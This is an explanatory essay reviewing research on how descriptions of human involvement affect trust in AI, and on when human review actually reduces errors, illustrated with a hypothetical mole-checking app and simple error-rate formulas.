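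These explanations can be true at the same time. A half-point rise in trust for the expert might come partly from people expecting her to correct errors and partly from their wanting someone to complain to. Comparing her with the untrained worker would help show how much of the rise depends on skill, though skill may also make her explanations more convincing.

People can easily overestimate how much individual attention to an applicant improves a decision. Newman and colleagues cite research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 in which simple statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did, including in hiring and parole. A loan officer who makes an exception for a sympathetic applicant may be right about that applicant and still make the bank's decisions less accurate overall. The applicant may still reasonably prefer the loan officer, because he cares about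 his own case rather than the bank's average.

Loan applicants usually don't have the figures they would need to judge whether a person or an automated system performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Such people may be wrong, but they aren't ignoring evidence. By contrast, the 28% who chose Dr. Jones over a more accurate computer had both success rates. Some may have mistakenly disbelieved the figures, while others may have accepted them but thought that a doctor should decide even if that led to more bad outcomes.

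## What happens to the rating once people use the system

Someone who has used the mole app for a year can judge it by his experience as well as its description. If it has twice called a harmless mole dangerous, the sentence about the doctor may no longer impress him. But his behaviour may not change along with his opinion.

### Ratings before and after use

Kluy, Deml and Roesler (2026) set out to measure both in *From Input to Interaction*, a poster from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and George Mason University. The 122 participants, who weren't AI experts, had to find the odd image in a set, if there was one, with an AI's help. Before starting, they read a description in which humans had either a large or a small part in training the AI. There was also a control group. Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness after the description and again after using the AI 40 times.

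Two statements in the poster are hard to reconcile. The first is that human involvement goes with higher ratings at first and more dependence on the AI, but the difference in ratings disappears after use. The second is that people took in what they read about human involvement, but the content "might be irrelevant for perceived trustworthiness".

The second statement is more likely to be the finding. Kluy and colleagues ask whether people took in the descriptions, whether human involvement affected their evaluation, and how they behaved, and the poster's conclusions seem to answer those questions in that order. The first statement reads more like a prediction based on the earlier studies they cite, including Ashoori and Weisz's. If both are findings, Kluy and colleagues may mean that the description stops mattering once people have used the AI. They label the work preliminary, and no full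 paper seems to have followed, so it is weak evidence both that initial ratings rise and that the rise later disappears.

Ratings were quite high before use and fell afterward. Participants had seen the AI miss an odd image and raise a false alarm. Of the 122 participants, 78.7% overruled the miss, 70.5% overruled the false alarm, and 90% overruled at least one, so about 59% overruled both. People working with the AI were right 88.55% of the time. If the AI made only those two errors in 40 attempts, accepting all its suggestions would have given 95% accuracy, so some people must also have overruled it when it was right.

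### How behaviour can outlast a rating

A description can go on affecting behaviour after the ratings have converged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a description as much weight as ten images' worth of experience. Those who read about human trainers expect the AI to be right 95% of the time, and the others expect 85%. Both groups then see the same results and average them with what they expected. After n images, the gap between the groups is

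gap = 10 points × 10 / (10 + n)

After 40 images the gap is 2 points, which a questionnaire could easily miss. But the gap is close to 10 points when people make their first decisions, and it averages about 4 over all 40 decisions. A measure that counts every decision would therefore reflect a gap about twice as large as the one at the final rating.

Habit could have a similar effect, because a person who decides in the first few minutes how carefully to check the AI may keep working that way even after changing their mind about it. One participant in Kluy and colleagues' study reported essentially just following the AI, while another studied the images carefully.

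The calculation assumes that people can tell when the AI is wrong. People looking for the odd image can, but a patient can't tell whether "looks harmless" was correct and might not find out for years, if ever. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, using the app gives him hardly any new cues about its accuracy, so n stays near zero and the sentence about the doctor keeps nearly all its weight. An experiment with odd images may therefore make initial trust look more temporary than it is in medicine.

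### A better description and more agreement

*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system's description had a clearer effect on what people did with its output than on how much they said they trusted the system. In the experiment, 42 students did a practice job interview over video. Some days later, they rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and anxiety.

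They then read about the AI that had supposedly analysed their interview. In the basic version, a graduate student had built a simple model from 150 interview transcripts. In the advanced version, Meta had built a neural network using 63 million news articles and over 100 transcripts. The students had to pass a short quiz on the description before they saw the AI's scores for twelve answers, including the earlier six. They then rated all twelve themselves.

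Three trained people had scored the interviews by the same method for both groups, without any AI. The table lists how strongly the description affected each measure. The effect size r is zero if the groups don't differ and grows with the difference. The last two values are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Measure | Effect size r | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Students moved their earlier ratings towards the AI's | 0.44 | 0.004 |
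| Students' ratings were close to the AI's | 0.42 | 0.007 |
| Students said they agreed with its advice | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| Students said they would apply its advice | 0.31 | 0.044 |
| Students said they would use the system | 0.28 | 0.061 |
| Students said they trusted the system | 0.17 | 0.269 |

All six differences favour the advanced description. Chu and colleagues suggest that a description may affect reliance without affecting trust, but the evidence for this is thin. With 21 students in each group, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference in trust of half a standard deviation. Still, only the first two results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six measures, and those two come from the ratings students gave rather than from what they said about the system.

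The students answered the trust questions only at the end, so we don't know whether the groups differed more before they saw any output. The descriptions also didn't mention a human reviewer. If anything, a human was more visible in the basic version, in which a student collected the transcripts at her or his own university. The experiment does show that a few lines of text can change how people use output, even when its quality is the same.

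### A colleague who has checked the advice

A hiring experiment tested a statement much more like the mole app's extra sentence. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to imagine they were team leaders assessing three job applicants. Participants rated each applicant, saw the recommendation of an AI called TalentMatchPro, and rated the applicant again. One group also read that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations.

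The measure was the weight of advice, the same kind of measure that Logg and colleagues used:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

| What participants read or did | Average weight of advice | p-value against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone made the recommendation | 0.06 | |
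| A colleague made it with the AI's help | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| They set the AI's priorities themselves | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| An experienced colleague had verified it | 0.33 | 0.011 |

Only the last difference is significant at the 0.0125 threshold that Zysk and colleagues set to allow for four comparisons. The colleague was fictional and the recommendations were scripted, so the sentence alone seems to have made people rely more on the AI.

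The effect may be smaller than it looks, because 0.06 is a strangely low figure, far below the 0.45 in Logg and colleagues' experiment. The measure can also give extreme scores when someone's first rating is close to the advice. A person who starts at 70, sees a recommendation of 72 and ends at 68 gets a score of −1 for a trivial change. A few such scores could pull down the average of a group of 46 people, and scores in that group varied more than in any other. The paper also has a small inconsistency, since its main test implies 187 participants, not 181.

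Zysk and colleagues didn't ask about trust, so their experiment can't show whether what people said differed from what they did. But they add a missing comparison from the medical experiment by Reis and colleagues, which measured what people said. In that experiment, people did not rate advice from a human using AI significantly better than advice from AI alone. That matches the weaker result for the colleague who used the AI.

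### Recruiters who trusted the human and followed the algorithm

Trust and reliance moved in opposite directions in an experiment with 694 people who screen job applications in France. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, gave each participant a job description and two CVs, one clearly better suited to the job. Some participants also received a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency, some received one from an algorithm, and a control group received none. Half of the recommendations favoured the better CV and half favoured the worse one.

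Afterwards, the recruiters rated the human's recommendation 0.44 points more trustworthy than the algorithm's on a 9-point scale. The gap was almost the same when both sources gave bad advice, but the algorithm's bad advice changed more decisions. Without any recommendation, 35.8% of recruiters put the worse CV first, compared with 40% when the human recommended it and 55.4% when the algorithm did.

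Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux note that this looks like automation bias, but they also offer a more charitable explanation, that recruiters may have assumed the algorithm had detected something in the application that they had missed.

The format of the advice might matter too. The algorithm ranked applicants by how well they matched the job, while the human's opinion came in excerpts from phone conversations. A matching rate is easier to turn into a score than a remark from a phone call.

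The evidence that the algorithm had more influence overall is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Switching from good to bad advice changed the gap between the two CVs' scores by 0.83 points when the advice came from the algorithm and by 0.44 when it came from the human, but the difference between those changes isn't statistically significant. The human's good advice helped slightly more than the algorithm's, which partly offsets the greater harm done by the algorithm's bad advice.

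Longer experience may lower trust. Recruiters who had already used such software at work trusted the algorithm's recommendation about 0.27 points less than those who hadn't, after adjustment for age, personality and general trust in automation. They may have learned from mistakes the software made, or their companies may have bad software.

People can also rely on a source for reasons that have little to do with trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, partly because those people had taught the material before and knew where students struggle. But the students relied more on AI because it was available whenever they needed it and they could ask it a stupid question without anyone knowing. The interviews can't establish how common this pattern is, but a patient who trusts doctors completely might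 likewise use the mole app at midnight because no doctor is available.

### People who must act on the advice

The recruiters had to make a decision, while participants in many other experiments only judged a piece of text. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* distinguishes "bystanders", who evaluate content from a human or an AI without acting on it, from "decision-makers", who have to accept or reject a recommendation.

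Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. So a patient deciding whether to see a doctor may care more about human involvement than a participant rating an imaginary app.

This fits poorly with the experiments on source labels in which people rated AI-labelled text lower but responded to it much as they did to human text. The results may differ because bystanders can often judge the content itself. A reader can tell whether an advert is any good, but someone given a health plan can't tell whether it will work, so she has more reason to rely on who wrote it. If so, whether people can check the advice matters more than whether they have to act on it.

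The recruiters don't fully fit this pattern either. They had to make decisions, and they trusted the human more, but the algorithm's bad advice influenced them more than the human's did. The summary doesn't give the number of decision-makers who made real choices and the number who only said what they would do. The comparison is also between a human and an AI, not between an AI with and without a human reviewer.

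### Being the human in the loop

People can also correct the system themselves. Unlike people who only read about someone else's corrections, they see the system's errors and have some power over them.

In a 2018 follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Zysk and colleagues report that having slight control also made people rate the algorithm more highly, so in this case stated opinion and use improved together. They also cite similar work by Westphal and colleagues, in which people who could adjust an AI's recommendations trusted it more and complied with it more.

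Who adjusts the results seems to matter. In Newman and colleagues' experiment on bonuses, other people could adjust the algorithm's results, but participants still saw the process as less fair than one led by staff.

Having control over a system can also feel like unpaid work correcting it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that asking users for feedback lowered their trust in the system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the same researchers, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, report three experiments they ran to find out when this happens.

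In the first experiment, people reviewed 90 photos in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. In the other two experiments, an AI classified passages from textbooks as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classification, and some also chose better words. Judging which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, unlike judging whether a face is in a photo.

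The AI was right 80% of the time in every round of every experiment. It never learned from feedback, though many participants believed it did.

| Task | Participants | Effect of the kind of feedback on trust | Estimated accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in photos | 107 | Not significant | Fell |
| Textbook passages | 144 | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Rose |
| Textbook passages, order varied | 94 | Not significant (p = 0.23) | Rose |

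Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in the photo task, but their detailed results don't support that. People who redrew boxes did not trust the AI significantly less, and their lower estimates of its accuracy narrowly missed significance. The only significant difference, and only barely, was that they thought the AI had declined more over time than the other participants did.

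The earlier study remains the main evidence for a loss of trust. The first experiment can't independently confirm that finding, because two of the experiment's four groups consist of the earlier study's participants.

The explanation based on opinion versus fact is also untested. The text task differed from the photo task in other ways, such as the list of words, which gave people some idea of why the AI made its decisions. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an experiment that varies subjectivity directly.

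The last column of the table shows that people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, when neither had changed. Experience doesn't automatically bring ratings closer to a system's real performance, even when people can see the correct answers. A user who loses his initial trust in the mole app may be replacing one wrong estimate of its performance with another.

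If correcting errors does lower trust, the doctor who reviews the app's results may come to think worse of it than the patients who have read about her do. She remembers the bad results because she had to fix them, while the patients mostly see the corrected ones. Her low opinion could lead her to check more carefully or to overrule the app when it is right.

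## How much a human check actually improves the output

Whether a doctor's review improves the mole app's results depends on how often the app is wrong, how often she corrects its mistakes, and how often she overrules it when it is right.

### The error rate after review

Three numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how much a reviewer improves the output. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The false overturn rate, f, is the share of the system's correct outputs that she wrongly changes.

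After review, some outputs are wrong because the system made an error and the reviewer missed it. These are e(1 − c) of all outputs. Others are wrong because the system was right and the reviewer changed the result, which adds (1 − e)f. So

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is e. Review therefore helps only if the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)f. The two are equal when

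e = f / (c + f)

Suppose the doctor catches 30% of the app's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct results (these numbers are invented). The table shows how these checks would affect 1,000 results from three versions of the app.

| | App wrong 10% of the time | App wrong 6.25% of the time | App wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 62.5 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 30 | 18.75 | 6 |
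| Correct results she makes wrong | 18 | 18.75 | 19.6 |
| Errors after review | 88 | 62.5 | 33.6 |
| Error rate after review | 8.8% | 6.25% | 3.36% |

The doctor is equally skilled in all three columns. Her review reduces the worst app's errors by 12% but increases the best app's errors by 68%, because a better app gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct results that she might wrongly change. The company can write "A doctor reviews each result" in every case. If that sentence makes readers expect the best app to be more accurate, the increase is excess trust.

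Even a false overturn rate of 2% matters, because it applies to nearly everything the doctor sees. If there are only two verdicts, "harmless" and "suspicious", review helps only when more than half of her changes are right. She gets 30 of 48 changes right with the worst app, but only about 6 of 26 with the best.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also replaces it with the right answer, but an editor who spots a mistake in a paragraph may not fix it correctly. It also assumes that all errors are equally bad and that c and f stay the same when the system improves. The last assumption is doubtful, because people check differently when they expect fewer mistakes.

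A doctor who approves everything without looking has a catch rate and a false overturn rate that are both zero, so she doesn't change the error rate. With the best app, patients would get more correct results from her than from the conscientious doctor in the table.

### When people improve on an AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

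| Human and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

The first row, which a company would want to advertise, measures what an AI adds to a person. For the mole app, we need to know what a person adds to an AI, and the last row comes closest to measuring that. Involving a person made the results worse by about half a standard deviation where the AI was better, but the two together did better than either alone where the person was better.

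One experiment gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying bird species. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they made the AI's answers worse. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

The formula gives a rough idea of what these people did. On the birds, they cut the AI's errors from 27 to 10 per 100 answers, so they must have corrected at least 63% of them. On the hotel reviews, they added 4 errors per 100, so they must have spoiled at least 5% of the AI's correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would mean that skill raises c and lowers f.

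The pattern comes mostly from comparing different experiments, so something other than relative skill could explain part of it. Comparing a team with the higher of two scores is also slightly unfair to the team, since the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams did better on average than the better of the two (+0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant.

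These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found nearly the same pattern in 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

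For the update, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. They acknowledge the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The update's results agree with those from 2024, which is reassuring because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who work with an automated system often accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system gave no alert, as when a doctor looks closely only at the moles an app has flagged. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the doctor sees that a mole has an irregular border but still approves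 the app's "looks harmless" result.

Research on pilots, drivers and plant operators suggests that people catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. They come to assume that it will be right, and they turn their attention to other work. People tend to stay alert when a system fails often, and their inattention does little damage when it almost never fails. The dangerous systems are those in between, which are reliable enough that people stop checking but still make mistakes that matter.

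Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes several reasons why people miss a machine's errors. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and errors become rarer as the machine improves. A doctor who reviews 200 results a day sees 20 errors from an app that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 4 from one that is wrong 2% of the time. People also lose skills they no longer practise. And if a company uses a machine because people judge certain cases badly, those people will also find it hard to judge which of the machine's decisions to reject.

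If that doctor's catch rate fell from 30% to 15% and she still spoiled 2% of correct results, the break-even point would rise from 6.25% to about 12%. She would make the results slightly worse even with the worst app in the table. But inattention usually lowers both rates, because someone who changes fewer results will also spoil fewer. If both rates fell by half, the break-even point would stay the same and her effect, good or bad, would be half as large.

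Unreliable systems don't always keep people alert. Green cites a study in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, so at most a third of the matches can have been right. The officers may have had too little feedback to notice the errors, or may have assumed that nobody would give them a system that bad.

According to Green, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrule an algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. This suggests a high false overturn rate, meaning that judges often reject correct recommendations. Nobody can calculate the rate exactly, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble and returned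 for his trial.

Warnings and explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 update found a larger gain when the AI gave explanations, but only relative to people working alone, so this may not mean that people caught more of the AI's errors.

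### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. It recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

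One group had no help. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some professionals overrode it in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred.

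The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a fair system as an unfair one. Both descriptions fit a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, which reports that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the advice about half the time. So the overseers didn't follow the AI blindly, but their disagreement wasn't selective enough to be useful.

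A reviewer has to reject bad output more often than good output. If she rejects both equally often, she helps only when the system is wrong more than half the time. The experiment didn't measure these two rejection rates, because it compared advice from two AIs rather than right and wrong advice from one. The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI, since it predicted the applicants' performance more accurately (about 91%, against 85% for the fair one).

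*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in an experiment on screening CVs. The researchers had 528 people evaluate candidates with simulated AI recommendations that were biased by race, and concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency.

### Catch rates with current AI

Few studies have measured how many errors people catch in the work of current AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems already in use, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

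*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three X-ray experiments that a team of AI agents ran with a human. The human detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. If a reviewer caught 12% of errors but also spoiled 2% of correct outputs, her review would improve the output only when the system was wrong more than about 14% of the time.

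Those percentages may underestimate what a careful person could find, because the agents corrected many of their own errors first. The human also noticed problems the agents had missed. For example, the human pointed out that the measurements had drifted towards one crystal structure when the team was supposed to study another, and two of the agents then found the cause and fixed it. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

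People who oversee coding agents can check the work actively and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, even though the number of defects they found varied a good deal. A company would therefore learn little about how many defects its reviewers catch by asking them how confident they are.

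An AI can also do the reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI check another's summaries of company accounts for errors the researchers had added. When it could look up only one figure, the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, roughly twice as many as it would have caught by picking the figure at random. This result doesn't show how well people review, but a company can use it as a benchmark for its human reviewers.

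The paper also compares the time spent on checking with the time lost to errors. A lookup took 3 minutes, and an error that slipped through wasted 10 hours. Checking everything in a summary took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that rate, checking would take more time than it saved, even if it reduced errors.

Two systems with similar error rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to locate.

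### More output than people can read

All of this assumes someone looks at the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can inspect before they take effect.

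| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers had about twice as many pull requests each. On these figures, for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, from 39 to 65, but the share of all pull requests that received one fell by almost half.

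He and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors reviewers caught. If reviewers caught 30% of the errors in the pull requests they reviewed, the fall in coverage alone would lower the share caught across all pull requests from about 27% to 20%. That share could have fallen further if reviewers read less of the code when they approved it without a comment, but a reviewer may also leave no comment because she read the code and found nothing wrong.

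The quality of the code didn't appear to drop sharply. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they weren't especially likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code. These measures are crude and can miss defects nobody has found yet. Automated review may also have caught some defects in code that people no longer reviewed, or the human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching many. Among the changes that people did review, AI-written ones received about 9% more comments than others, so familiarity with AI hadn't made reviewers uniformly careless.

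### Where a human check is worth having

The bird experiment shows how much people can add when they know a subject better than the AI does. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, cites an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool for assessing reports of child neglect. According to The Parliament Magazine, drivers have also successfully taken over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger. In each case, the person could see something the system had missed or misjudged.

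Appeals make review more useful because they direct the reviewer to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a bank's software is wrong about 2% of all applicants but about 15% of those who appeal, since people with a good case have more reason to complain. A loan officer who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions would lower the error rate among appeals from 15% to 12.2%. If she reviewed every applicant with the same accuracy, she would raise the overall error rate from 2% to about 3.4%. Applicants who appeal may also give her facts that the software didn't have.

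However, Green objects that appeals leave it to people to ask for help after a decision has already harmed them, and many won't know how. A patient who is told that a melanoma "looks harmless" has no reason to appeal.

Some errors are also much worse than others. With the best app in the first table, the doctor corrects 6 errors and spoils about 20 correct results. If the 6 are missed melanomas and the 20 are needless appointments, her check is worth having if a missed melanoma is more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless appointment, and almost everyone would agree that it is. But if she also changes some correct warnings to "looks harmless", she creates the errors that patients most want her to prevent. The company therefore needs to know how often she corrects errors and how often she spoils correct results, separately for warnings and for reassuring results.

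Preventing rare disasters is a good reason to involve a person, but people are worst at watching for rare events. The timing of the check also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output isn't enough for agents whose actions are costly or irreversible, so people need to supervise them while they work. If an agent deletes the wrong files, someone who reads its report afterward is too late to prevent the loss.

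Human oversight can have a purpose even if it doesn't reduce errors. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and autonomy among the reasons for it. The formula doesn't count what a loan officer contributes to any of these, or the value of explaining a refusal. Laux also warns that if the oversight doesn't work, people's trust in the system is misplaced and may harm them.

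A human reviewer can even make accountability worse by taking the blame for other people's decisions. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green reports that the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

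## Designing human review and telling users about it

Laux bases his warning about misplaced trust partly on Aoki's experiment. If telling people that a human is involved is enough to raise their trust, a company can gain trust by adding a reviewer who changes nothing.

If the mole app's doctor approves every result, her involvement can harm a patient who would have seen a dermatologist but stays at home because he thinks one has already checked his mole.

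One objection to this argument is that mentioning a doctor who does nothing can make people's expectations more accurate. In the invented example from the first section, the app alone got 88 of 100 results right. Readers expected 92 with the doctor and 80 without her, so even if she did nothing, 92 would still be closer to the truth. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, argues that the goal should be calibrated reliance, which means relying on an AI when it improves decisions and holding back when it doesn't. By that standard, too little trust is also a problem. But mentioning an idle doctor corrects it only by luck, and the company could publish the app's accuracy instead.

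### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The mole app's doctor could fail any of them.

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. She lacks this if patients get their results before she opens the file, or if nobody acts on her corrections.
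- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see what to do. She lacks this if she gets the app's verdict without the photo.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. She lacks this if she is exhausted, or if the work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. She lacks this if she only wants to clear her queue, or if she changes results in order to feel needed.

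The conditions can help a company find out why a review fails, but not whether it succeeds. A rested, well-meaning, expert doctor might still introduce more errors than she corrects. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she doesn't know enough, but the company would discover this only by measuring her work. Their paper is conceptual, and they acknowledge that some of its practical advice still needs a lot of empirical research.

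*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on design workshops to apply the same conditions to reviewers' screens and tasks. It suggests that reviewers are more likely to have good intentions if their work is satisfying, although a designer can't stop someone who means harm.

### Which cases to review

One way to choose cases for human review is by their stakes. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose closer human involvement for riskier systems, but they haven't tested the scheme. Even when the stakes are high, a reviewer may add more errors than she corrects.

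Like appeals, human review is more useful when it covers the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. A person picks from the set if it has more than one answer; otherwise the single answer stands. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which limiting people to the answers in the set made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

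It may be better not to let the reviewer choose her own cases. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone, but only when the AI decided which cases to hand over to a person. People were bad at deciding when to use the AI because they couldn't tell which cases were hard for them.

The next table uses the best app from the previous section, which gets 20 of 1,000 results wrong. As before, each doctor catches 30% of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 2% of the correct results. Suppose the app marks 100 photos as uncertain, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors.

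| Arrangement | Photos doctors read, per 1,000 results | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 20 |
| One doctor reads every photo | 1,000 | 33.6 |
| One doctor reads the uncertain photos | 100 | 18.2 |
| Two doctors read every photo, and either can change the result | 2,000 | 48.6 |
| Two doctors read every photo, and both must agree to change the result | 2,000 | 18.6 |
| Three doctors read every photo, and the majority decides | 3,000 | 16.8 |
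| Three doctors read the uncertain photos, and the majority decides | 300 | 17.5 |

Results improve when one doctor reads a tenth of the photos but get worse when the same doctor reads all of them. The rule for combining opinions matters even more. A company could truthfully write "Two doctors check each result" whether its arrangement leaves 18.6 errors or 48.6.

The rows with several doctors are optimistic because they assume the doctors make mistakes independently. In practice, two dermatologists will often misjudge the same mole. If they always made the same mistakes, two would be no more accurate than one.

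If the doctor reviews only the cases the app is unsure about, 8 errors go unseen. The doctor should also read a random sample of the results the app is sure about. Otherwise, the company won't notice if that number rises to 30.

### How the reviewer works

Seeing the system's answer first may change how a reviewer judges the case. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant, then becomes more likely to consider him dangerous and pays more attention to facts that fit the score. They describe two possible remedies. One is to make people think about the case for a while before they decide, which seems to reduce the effect somewhat, although people then like the system less. The other is to hide the system's answer until the reviewer has made up her own mind.

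For the mole app, the doctor could record a verdict from the photo alone, then see the app's verdict and look again if they differ. This would also give the company evidence that she had looked at the photo. But it takes more time and may make her too attached to her own opinion. Irlenbusch cites a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana in which full automation did better than people assisted by an AI, because the evaluators ignored its recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

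Reviewers need enough time because hurried people tend to defer to the system. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Jung and Seiter in which people under time pressure became less confident in their own forecasts and relied more on an algorithm. A doctor who reviews 200 photos in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If she reviewed only the tenth that the system was uncertain about, she could spend up to 24 minutes on each.

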